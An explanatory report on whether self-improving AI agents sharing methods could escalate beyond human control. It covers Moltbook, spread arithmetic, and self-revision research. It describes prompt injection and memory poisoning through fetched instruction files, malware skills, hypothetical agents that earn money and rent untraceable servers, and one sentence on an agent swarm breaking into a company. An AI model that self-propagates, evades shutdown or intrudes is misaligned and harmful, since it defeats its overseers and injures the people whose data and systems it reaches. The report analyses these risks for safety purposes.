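# Runaway iteration among AI agents: how it could happen and what evidence would show it

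## The question and where it came from

Runaway iteration among AI agents is a hypothetical process in which software agents repeatedly improve their own working methods, share the improvements with one another and build on them, until people can no longer steer or stop the process. Consumer software already has several of the parts this would need. In early 2026, a forum for AI agents drew worldwide attention, and people began to argue publicly about whether those parts could ever combine to produce runaway iteration.

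### Agents and the text they run on

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, which may include a web browser, an email account or a computer's command line. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model writes the next command, without a person prompting each step. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change while the agent works, even if it runs for a month.

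The text around the model changes. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that a set of plain text files in the agent's workspace defines its behaviour. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, SOUL.md holds personality and rules of conduct, USER.md holds facts about the owner, AGENTS.md holds working conventions and safety guidelines, and MEMORY.md holds long-term notes. The agent reads these files at the start of every session. This report calls any such text an "instruction file", including the system prompt that a developer writes and the "skills" that package a method for one kind of task.

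The agent can also edit many of these files. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* directs an agent that has learned a lesson to update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill, and it lists maintaining the memory files among the tasks that need no permission. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with "This file is yours to evolve." The agent is supposed to tell the user about a change but doesn't need the user's approval. What an agent writes on Monday can therefore govern its work on Tuesday, so a single agent is enough to form the loop.

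Two agents need only a shared channel to iterate on each other's work, meaning any place where one can read what the other wrote, such as a message board, a code library or a team record. Moltbook, the forum that started the public argument, is one such channel. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joins it. The owner sends the agent a link to a skill file on the site. The agent reads the file, copies it and several companion files into its own skills folder, and registers an account. It then schedules a recurring task to fetch another file from moltbook.com every four hours or more and follow the instructions in it. On these visits the agent can also read posts and write its own. Some early posts were practical, including one that explained how to operate an Android phone remotely and linked to a setup guide. An agent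 that stored that method as a skill and then posted a better version would have completed one round of iteration, with the improved version available for the next round.

### Moltbook and the first reactions

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post and people watch. Two days later, Willison's screenshot of the home page showed 32,912 agents. By the fifth day, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site listed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts. One agent had created a religion, "Crustafarianism", and a website for it. Another had complained that humans were taking screenshots, and replies proposed a language for agents only.

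Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called what was happening there the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently. In AI writing, "takeoff" means a period when AI systems improve too fast for human institutions to keep pace. The Daily Dot reported that Elon Musk replied that these were "the very early stages of the singularity".

The evidence behind these remarks was poor. Platformer reported that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting were fake, and Business Today (2026) relayed *MIT Technology Review*'s finding that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post he shared about private spaces. The number of accounts was also unreliable as a count of agents. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reported that the security firm Wiz had traced the 1.5 million accounts to about 17,000 people, or about 88 each, and that a Wiz researcher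 could register a million agents in minutes. Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, worked with roughly 185,000 active agents.

Still, faked screenshots do not show that the rest was fake. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had his own agent take part and found that its comments resembled all the others. He added in *Best Of Moltbook* that the comments came too fast for people to have typed them all, though a person might be behind any particularly striking one. His follow-up, *Moltbook*, offers a better test than sincerity, which is whether a post has real causes and real effects. For example, if agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether their owners find work held up one day a week. This is also the right test for runaway iteration, since a loop of agents acting out a science-fiction plot would be just as hard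 to stop as any other if the acting changed files, moved money or recruited more agents. Karpathy soon called the site a dumpster fire, but he still held that large networks of agents deserve attention in principle.

### The argument for escalation

Stripped of the screenshots, the worry can be put as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Agents can revise the instructions they work from.
2. Useful revisions spread, because other agents read and adopt them.
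3. Linked agents achieve more than the same agents working singly.
4. Gains feed further gains: each improvement makes the next one larger or quicker to find.
5. People notice and respond more slowly than the loop turns.

Therefore a loop that begins small could speed up until people can no longer steer or stop it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has come close to holding all of this. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) compared Moltbook to a Wright brothers demonstration flight. He wrote that earlier demonstrations had mostly linked tens or perhaps hundreds of agents, while this one linked tens of thousands in messy real-world conditions. He described such sites as a giant scratchpad where every agent can read and write, and asked how agents might use it to influence newcomers and coordinate on a large scale. He did not claim to have seen such coordination happen.

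Clark drew the claims about compounding and slow human response from a different source, a workshop report on the automation of AI research from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. In his summary, human oversight of research would probably decline as AI does more of the work, and faster progress would make it harder for anyone to notice what was happening, understand it and intervene. Returns to AI labour would compound while returns to human labour diminished. The report includes speculation about productivity reaching ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times that of human researchers alone. Clark also reported the workshop's finding that experts disagree widely about how fast this would happen.

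These are two different loops. Agents on a forum revise text without changing model weights, while agents that do AI research help produce the new weights of a more capable successor. The forum loop repeats in hours and needs nobody's approval, but the research loop depends on a company's training runs. An observer may mistakenly attribute the forum's speed and the research laboratory's power to a single process.

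The argument depends on the premise that improvements lead to further improvements. OpenClaw's own templates show that agents can revise their instructions, and Moltbook gave them a place to share those revisions. But if every agent on the forum adopts the method for operating a phone, they may all get better at operating phones and improve no further. Spread alone produces a one-time improvement across many agents. Improvement accelerates only if the method also helps agents find the next method.

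### The argument against it

The opposing case needs four premises.

1. Fixed weights cap the gains: better instructions can only draw out abilities that the model already has.
2. Errors pile up when agents build on one another's unchecked work.
3. Exchanges among agents stall, because the agents repeat themselves or drop what they began.
4. People supply the agents, the computing power and the tasks.

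Therefore the gains level off, and the loop stops when people stop feeding it.

The claim that people supply everything drew the most attention at the time. *On Moltbook* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted *MIT Technology Review*'s judgement that the bots' posts were "more puppetry than autonomy", along with a statement by Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai that nothing happens on Moltbook without explicit human direction. The claim is fair about who creates the accounts and writes the first prompts, but it goes too far if applied to every act, because the periodic task brings an agent back to the site without a new command. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) makes the more careful claim that an account can stay active by itself, but its operator can still set the goals and subjects.

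Alexander gave examples of agents stalling and making errors. He found that agents on Moltbook were much better at starting things than at continuing them, and he linked this to a measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about four hours. He had not yet seen a supposedly agent-built project that didn't appear to involve a human. One agent thanked another for a workflow that had ended its habit of debating software designs for weeks, but it could not have had that habit, because the agents on the site had existed for only a few weeks. An agent that believed this testimonial would have been relying on a made-up experience. In another case, an agent picked up *ikhlas*, an Islamic concept of sincerity, from a fellow agent and then inserted it everywhere. Alexander guessed that a messaging app had permanently put the other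 agent's words in the recipient's prompt. If so, the concept was successfully passed on, but it made the recipient worse.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook's Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* likewise reports that researchers, including Vijoy Pandey of Cisco's Outshift unit, thought the episode showed the limits of current agents. The four-hour limit applies to one model, and newer models can carry out longer tasks, so an argument that relies on agents stalling has to be checked again as models change.

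Fixed weights limit the agents more firmly, but only within one generation of models. Clark asked what would happen if someone filtered Moltbook for its most useful exchanges and trained the next model on them. The agents' text would then affect the weights, though slowly and only through a human decision. He also asked about models that are good enough to run such agents and whose weights anyone can download. Their makers could not cut off access, and the agents would multiply according to the computing power available. People would still supply the machines, but it would no longer be clear who could stop the agents. But Clark allowed that a few stages of AI research that remain hard for AI could hold back all the rest.

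### The nearer danger

A third group thinks acceleration is the wrong thing to watch. Willison thought much of what the agents wrote echoed the science fiction in their training data, and he told *The New York Times* that most of it was "complete slop". But he was alarmed by the agents' instruction to fetch a file from the internet every few hours and obey it. If the site's owner turned malicious, or an intruder altered the file, every agent with the standard setup would fetch the new instructions on its next visit.

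The general weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as though its owner had written them. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. Platformer reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks added persistent memory as a fourth element, because an attacker can plant harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory files that combine into a working instruction days later.

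Nolan reported that within days investigators had found 14 fake skills in OpenClaw's public skill library, all of them malware posing as cryptocurrency trading tools. Wiz found that a key visible in Moltbook's website code let anyone who used it read private messages and rewrite posts. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security called the episode a wake-up call. George Chalhoub of University College London told Nolan that the talk among agents was mostly performance, and that the episode was mainly interesting as a live demonstration of what security researchers had warned about.

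These critics rely on only part of the escalation argument, namely that agents have editable instructions and that text passes between them. Their argument does not require the agents to get better at anything, because a malicious instruction can empty many bank accounts even if it spreads unchanged.

### Growing and contained

The disagreement is easier to follow if we distinguish a dry run from a runaway process. A dry run is a trial in which agents iterate freely, the effects stay inside the trial, and all activity stops when people end it. A runaway process is a loop in which each round makes the next larger or stronger. The loop also supplies its own means to continue and outpaces people's ability to stop it.

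When people ask which of these they are looking at, they often merge the question of whether the loop is growing with the question of whether its effects are contained. Growth is a change from one round to the next, and it can be in numbers or in ability. The reproduction number R measures growth in numbers. It is the average number of further agents to which one agent passes an instruction or habit, which spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. The gain ratio m measures growth in ability. It is the size of one round's improvement divided by the size of the previous round's. Containment depends on what the agents can reach and who can switch them off. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways, shown here with invented examples.

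| | Effects contained | Effects not contained |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop growing** | Agents on an isolated cluster improve a shared code library faster each day, until the operator shuts the cluster down. | Agents pass on a skill that earns money and rents servers, and more copies run each week on accounts that nobody can trace. |
| **Loop not growing** | Ten agents in a sealed chatroom exchange compliments until the timer runs out. | One agent misreads a clean-up job, deletes a customer's database and stops. |

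A dry run can fall in either row of the left-hand column. A runaway process belongs in the top-right cell. A self-copying nuisance program that an internet provider can block in an afternoon also belongs there, because it is growing and uncontained, but it isn't a runaway process because people can still stop it.

A small trial in September 2026 shows how much containment depends on enforced limits. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* describes a dinner in New York at which 22 founders and investors ate together while 14 of their agents talked in an online chatroom. The organiser, investor Dorothy Chang, limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links, and told the agents to share only what their owners had allowed. An organiser can enforce a time limit from outside, but a rule about private information depends on the agents' obedience unless a filter backs it up. One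 indiscreet agent could have broken containment even if the agents' activity had not grown at all.

Moltbook, by contrast, was never contained, because its agents ran on their owners' machines, often with access to email and files. It is much less clear whether the loop was growing. Enthusiasts mistook the rapid rise in accounts for acceleration, but people could create accounts in bulk, so the count can't be used to estimate R. A lack of acceleration would not show that the arrangement was safe either. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, containment had plainly failed, whether or not anything was growing.

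## When a loop grows and when it dies out

Whether a loop feeds itself depends on the reproduction number R for spread, the gain ratio m for ability, and the time people take to react. A rise in the number of accounts, as on Moltbook, is not enough to tell. The arithmetic for each is simple, and much of the dispute about runaway iteration is about which values to use.

### Spread from agent to agent

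Epidemiologists borrowed R from demography, where it counted offspring. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, describe the usual calculation for a disease, which combines how often an infectious person meets others, the chance that a meeting passes on the infection, and how long the person stays infectious. The same product works for agents:

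R = contacts per round × chance of adoption per contact × rounds an agent stays active

Suppose an agent adopts a new layout for its notes and recommends it in its posts. Ten other agents read the posts each round, one reader in twenty adopts the layout, and the agent keeps recommending it for four rounds. R is then 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2. One agent leads to two more, and those two lead to four. After g steps the newest group has 2^g members, or R^g in general.

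If the operators wipe the agents' memory files after every round, each agent recommends the layout for only one round, so R falls to 0.5 and the habit dies out without a ban. A hundred agents that use the layout pass it to 50 others, which pass it to 25, and so on, for a total of 100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200 agents.

These are averages, and single chains vary a great deal. For the simplest random epidemic, *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* puts the variation in final size above the average size unless R is below about 0.41. One habit that died out after three agents is therefore weak evidence that R is low.

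R also falls as a habit spreads, because more contacts reach agents that already have it. Epidemiologists call the current value the effective reproduction number. If contacts are random, it equals the starting R multiplied by the share of agents not yet reached. With a starting R of 2 and a pool of 1,200 agents, the effective R falls to 1 when 600 have adopted the habit, and new groups of adopters stop getting larger. Even without that slowdown, ten doublings would take one agent to 1,024, and an eleventh would require more agents than the pool contains. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports such a decline among simulated language-model agents, with R dropping below 1 as unaffected agents became scarce.

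An R measured in one place may not hold in another. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible R values for measles ranging from 3.7 to 203.3, because contact rates differ so much between populations. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats R as something to estimate for each deployment, since limited capacity, repeated contacts and rules that block certain actions can shift the threshold.

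How fast a habit spreads depends on both R and the time it takes to pass from one agent to the next. A habit with R = 4 that takes a day to pass on doubles every 12 hours. One with R = 1.1 that takes an hour grows faster despite its smaller R, doubling in a little over seven hours.

### Cases that no agent passed on

A habit can appear in many agents without any of them copying it from another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* notes that shared prompts and common model versions can cause failures to cluster. Suppose a company releases a new model version in stages, so that 10 agents run it on Monday, 20 by Tuesday, 40 by Wednesday and 80 by Thursday. If the new version apologises in every message, the number of apologetic agents doubles daily. An observer who assumes that each agent takes a day to pass on the habit will calculate R = 2. The true value is zero, because the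 increase comes entirely from the company's release schedule.

Growth is harder to interpret when agents pick up a habit both from an outside cause and from each other. If the outside cause gives the habit to 100 new agents every round, and each affected agent passes it to an average of 0.5 others, the number of new cases per round runs 100, 150, 175, 187.5, approaching 200. The first few rounds look like the start of an epidemic, but R is 0.5 throughout, and the habit fades once the outside cause stops.

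Closing the shared channel stops the habit from spreading between agents, but it doesn't fix a faulty model version, which the company has to withdraw. If agents with no access to the channel develop the habit at the same rate as the others, transmission probably isn't the explanation.

### Gains in ability

For ability, the question is how each improvement compares in size with the one before. Suppose that agents revise their instruction file and their test score rises by 10 points in the first round. If m = 0.6, the next gains are 6, 3.6 and 2.16 points, and the total never passes 25:

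total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − m) = 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25

The first five rounds add about 23 of those points. The total rises steeply as m approaches 1, from 100 points at m = 0.9 to 1,000 at m = 0.99. When m is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points, so the total grows without limit. When m is above 1, each round adds more points than the one before.

A constant m is an assumption. If m varies, the total can grow without limit even when each gain is smaller than the last. For example, if the gain in each round is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), m is always below 1 but rises towards it, and the total eventually passes any figure. Reaching 100 points takes more than 12,000 rounds, however, so the lack of a ceiling can be harmless in practice.

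The value of m also depends on the scale used. A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so gains on it must eventually shrink whatever the agents do. Scales with no upper limit can still give different values of m. An essay titled *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares a capability index that rises in a nearly straight line with a measure of task length that rises exponentially, and argues that the two graphs are essentially the same with a transformed vertical axis. If an index rises 10 points every round, m is 1 on that index. If every 10 points also doubles the length of task the agents can manage, from one hour to two, four and eight, the gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, and m is 2 when measured in hours. Any claim about m therefore needs to state its unit, preferably one that matters to the task.

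A high R does not imply a high m. A joke could reach all 1,200 agents in a few days without making any of them better at anything. A single agent could also improve its own instruction file for weeks without sharing it, which would give a high m with R at zero. Spread can still raise m if it brings more agents into the search for improvements.

### Good's machine and Fermi's pile

The idea of self-reinforcing improvement is older than language models. Its best-known version is from 1965, when I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *Intelligence Explosion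 Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good had already described the mechanism in 1959, before he named it.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument shows only that each machine could design a better successor, not that the improvements stay large. In a series with m = 0.6, each machine also designs a better one, yet the series levels off at 25 points. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, which Yudkowsky quotes as the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. That amounts to m = 1, and it is the premise a sceptic should dispute.

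Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, explains the threshold with the first nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to, and it corresponds to R for agents. Adding bricks raised k, and rods covered in cadmium lowered it by absorbing neutrons. The team drew out a rod in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would keep rising. By Yudkowsky's account, k was then 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. That is 14 doublings, or growth of about 16,000 times.

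The pile grew slowly enough to control because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, the multiplication factor k would have been only 0.9946. Yudkowsky writes that if the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k could therefore produce a controlled experiment or a disaster, depending on how long each step took.

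In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles. He suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", giving back on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, and that a few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 because returns shrink quickly. For instance, if the return on work is its base-10 logarithm, a million units of work return 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 raises the return to about 6.000003. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up growth gradually, much as earlier technology did. In the "explosion", a system immediately reinvests its gains in better software or more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

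His evidence from chess supports both sides. Exponentially more computing power gives an unchanged chess program only linear gains in rating, which favours the fizzle. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware, so the limit on an unchanged program did not apply to chess programs in general.

He says he isn't arguing by analogy, and agents differ from the pile in two important ways. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, and nobody can yet calculate the equivalent threshold for agents. An agent pursuing a goal might also work around an obstacle, whereas uranium can't push out the cadmium rod.

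### Doublings before anyone steps in

What protected Fermi's team was a doubling time much longer than the time it took to push in a rod. The same comparison can be made for any growing loop:

doublings before anyone intervenes = delay ÷ doubling time

If the number of agents with a habit doubles every 3 hours and people intervene after 48 hours, there is time for 16 doublings. Starting from one agent, that would give 65,536 agents with the habit, but a pool of 1,200 would run out first. The last column below assumes that agents never lose the habit and that growth slows in proportion to the share of the pool already reached.

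| Delay | Doublings if nothing runs out | Agents, unlimited supply | Agents, pool of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 hours | 8 | 256 | 211 |
| 36 hours | 12 | 4,096 | 928 |
| 48 hours | 16 | 65,536 | 1,178 |

If the pool of agents is fixed, cutting the delay from 48 hours to 36 spares only about 250 agents, because most of the spread is over by hour 36. Cutting it to 12 hours spares nearly all of them. Making the pool ten times larger adds only about 3.3 doublings, or roughly 10 hours, before it runs out.

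Computing power also limits a loop, by capping how much work the agents can do per hour. If the servers can run 1,200 agents at full speed, 2,400 agents run at half speed and do the same total work. A fleet that reaches 1,200 agents after 30 hours and keeps running until hour 48 still does another 21,600 agent-hours of work, which could include deleting many files. The cap holds only while the agents cannot rent or steal more machines.

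Some of the delay would remain even if someone watched constantly, because a change in a trend takes time to show in the data. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, found that its method could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they occurred. If a loop doubles every 3 hours, waiting for four more doublings to be sure takes 12 hours, during which the number of affected agents can grow by a factor of up to 16.

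### Why early growth hides the ceiling

The main objection to reading danger into a fast start is that early growth looks the same whether or not a ceiling is near. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, work out why. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster up to an inflection point and then levels off. In its commonest form, the logistic curve, the growth rate at size y is

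k × (1 − y ÷ L)

where L is the ceiling and k is now the initial growth rate, not Fermi's multiplication factor. While y is small, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and L has hardly any effect. Take 16 agents with a new habit. In a pool of 1,200, growth has slowed by 1.3 per cent. In a pool of 1.2 million, it has slowed by about a thousandth of one per cent. Ordinary noise in the counts would hide the difference.

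Perfect data might not help either. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves that are purely exponential up to half their ceiling, so curves with different ceilings match exactly at first. They also simulate two epidemics in a population where 10 per cent differ from the rest in immunity and, in one version, in incubation time. The two are indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Something similar could happen if a habit spread first among agents on default settings and only later reached agents with locked instruction files.

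Forecasters who fit such curves early tend to put the turning point close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *Predictability* that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading.

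So the objection is right, but it also undermines claims that the ceiling is close. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, and had found that this length had grown exponentially since 2019. For example, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's, but they had chosen it to minimise that error, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the task lengths. Their second statistical model, which separates basic ability from the gains that came with training models to reason, put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. They acknowledged that data alone cannot rule out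 either continued exponential growth or a plateau.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released departed from their fitted curve. This is evidence against their date, but not against there being a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses a fairer test, which judges each candidate curve by how well it predicts data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Even this test can compare curves only over the period covered by the data.

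### Finding the ceiling

The most direct evidence comes after the inflection point. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past that point. For a loop that doubles every few hours, this evidence would usually arrive too late to help decide whether to stop it.

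Even before growth slows, the operator may know how many agents have access, how much computing power they can use and how much money they can spend. These limits restrict how far a loop can grow. For example, a habit that spreads through one message board cannot reach agents that never read it. It would also help to record what share of contacts reach agents that already have the habit. In a pool of 1,200 agents, that share is a quarter by the time 300 have adopted it, so the operator can measure the slowdown directly instead of guessing it from the curve.

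Knowing how the process works also helps. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly estimated the ceiling of a curve from five noisy points in its early part. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 attempts, their estimates averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. A single estimate would be much less certain than these averages.

Testing for a ceiling on ability requires different data. Each successive round's gain has to be measured on the same tasks and with the same model weights. Gains of 10, 6 and 3.6 points are easy to tell from three gains of 10 if the measurement error is about one point, but much harder if it is five. A falling m may show only that one method is running out. Alexander's essay gives the example of the airspeed record, where jets replaced propellers after propellers reached their limit, and ramjets later reached theirs at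 about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Agents refining one checklist would also show shrinking gains until one of them found something better than a checklist. The measurements therefore have to continue long enough to include the agents' attempts to find a new method after the old one stops producing gains.

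## How agents rewrite their own instructions

Since at least 2023, researchers have run loops in which agents revise themselves while the model's weights stay fixed. An agent attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, a model proposes a change to the agent's text or code, and the program keeps the change if the score rises. The grader is an automatic check, such as a set of software tests or a list of correct answers.

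### One round, step by step

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind that revises prompts. One of the paper's agents answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. It searches with the question, reads a summary of what it found, and writes a second query. Its initial prompt named only the fields to read and the field to produce.

The agent first attempts three practice tasks, and the program records everything the agent writes. These tasks need to resemble the eventual work. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise output rules, the practice tasks used different rules from the final test. One version of the loop lowered the small model Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 36.90 to 30.44 per cent, even though the program returns a revised prompt only if it does at least as well as the original on a set of validation tasks.

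The grader then scores the attempts. For the Wikipedia agent, it also lists the articles the agent has not found, which gives the next step more information than a score alone. If the grader rewards the wrong thing, the error carries into every later step.

Next, a model reads the prompt, the record, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. The Wikipedia agent's prompt grew into a page of advice. One piece of advice was that if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the agent should search for the region. The rewrite fails when the model draws the wrong lesson or its change breaks the agent.

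Finally, the program runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. With so few tasks, one lucky answer can decide the result, so if the prompt passes, the program also tests it on a larger validation set before later rounds can build on it. These checks use most of GEPA's attempts, so the loop's speed depends heavily on how quickly and cheaply the grader works.

### Prompts that evolve

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an older design, the "Gödel machine". As *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) summarises it, the machine accepts a rewrite of itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected usefulness. Nobody can supply such proofs for a language model, so later designs test each change in trial runs instead.

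*Promptbreeder* (2023) describes an early system that rewrites its own instructions. The system evolves both the prompts for a task and the "mutation prompts" that tell the model how to alter them. It can therefore improve how it revises prompts, but it doesn't invent new ways of evaluating the results.

GEPA's main addition is its rule for choosing which prompt to revise. It keeps every prompt that does best on at least one task and picks among these prompts at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. One run that instead always revised the prompt with the highest average score found a single improvement, then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, always revising the best prompt raised the average score from 48.84 to 54.89, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.28.

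Across six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.03 to 65.22, at a total cost of $86. The largest gain was on the Wikipedia questions, from 38 to 69 per cent. Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 45.23 to 54.85, with between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task. Far fewer revisions succeeded. On PUPA, where the task is to remove private details from a request before passing it to an outside model, the best prompt was four revisions away from the original.

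### Instruction files that grow

An agent that works for weeks accumulates notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that an agent can destroy its notes by rewriting them. They studied a method in which the model rewrites its whole file of notes after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email. At step 60 the file held 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent that the agent had scored with no notes.

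The ACE system avoids rewriting the whole instruction file. The same model does three jobs: it attempts a task, extracts lessons from the attempt, and turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the file and removes near-duplicates. Each entry includes counts of how often it helped or harmed, so the model can correct one entry without changing the others. A bad edit may still add a false lesson, but it can't delete hundreds of good ones.

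Using DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4 to 59.4 in at most five passes through the practice tasks. This took 357 attempts and about two hours and 40 minutes. In the same comparison, GEPA reached 46.4 after 1,434 attempts and 15 hours. On a financial labelling task, where the agent updated its file as it worked, one ACE run cost $2.90.

ACE tolerated noisy lessons and performed better than the unaided model unless every update was hostile. It also depends on the model's ability to extract useful lessons, and a long file is redundant for tasks that need only one short rule.

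### Agents that edit their own code

Editing a prompt or notes file doesn't change an agent's tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite the program that runs it. They started with a simple coding agent whose tools were a command line and a crude file editor. In each round, a separate model read the log of a failed task and suggested one general improvement, which the agent then made to its own code.

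Such edits can leave an agent unable to edit code. Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents still could, and the program discarded the rest. It kept the working agents in an archive, and any of them could become the parent of a later agent, though the program favoured high scorers with few working offspring. A line of agents could therefore continue after a drop in score. In the line that led to the best agent, the agents created at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but the line recovered and later produced an agent that beat all its predecessors.

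Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of tasks the agent solved on part of SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The group reports "significant" fees for model use. The agent had learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace text without overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

Two comparison runs separate the causes of the improvement. With no archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version, the SWE-bench score reached just 23 per cent. When the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them, the score reached 39 per cent, 11 points less than when the improver also improved itself. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the difference was 10 points. This is direct evidence for the premise that gains lead to further gains,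 although 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench did not depend on the improver improving itself.

### Where the designs stand in 2026

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards revising the whole "harness", meaning all the text and code around the model. In the paper's own design, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites its prompt, its tools and the code that manages its memory, and keeps notes on the changes. A fixed program outside the harness still calls the model, executes the commands and records the run.

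The best reported scores are now much higher. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a self-editing agent, SICA, that went from 17 to 53 per cent on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds. It also lists a score of 71 per cent for another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, on SWE-bench Verified, the version whose problems people have checked. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a possible parent by how well all its descendants perform. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench Verified problems with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

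These scores do not track progress in self-revision, because the agents ran on different models and different sets of problems, and a better model can raise the score before any revision begins. *Self-Harness* (2026) gives cleaner evidence because it keeps the model, the grader and the test procedure fixed. Scores improved in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. But the agents could change only declared parts of the harness, and the paper distinguishes this from open-ended self-improvement.

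Other successors extend what the loop can change. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself, which is reasonable because self-improvement is a coding task. The assumption would fail for an agent whose job is writing reviews. *Hyperagents* (2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure editable too, so that the procedure can get better whatever the agent's task is.

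The loops are also getting faster. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) evolves both an instruction file and the method for writing it. It reports training 13.6 times as fast as ACE, with 4.8 times fewer attempts. This speed affects people's ability to respond even if the final scores barely move, because a loop with shrinking gains can still make its changes before anyone reviews them.

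### Do the gains shrink?

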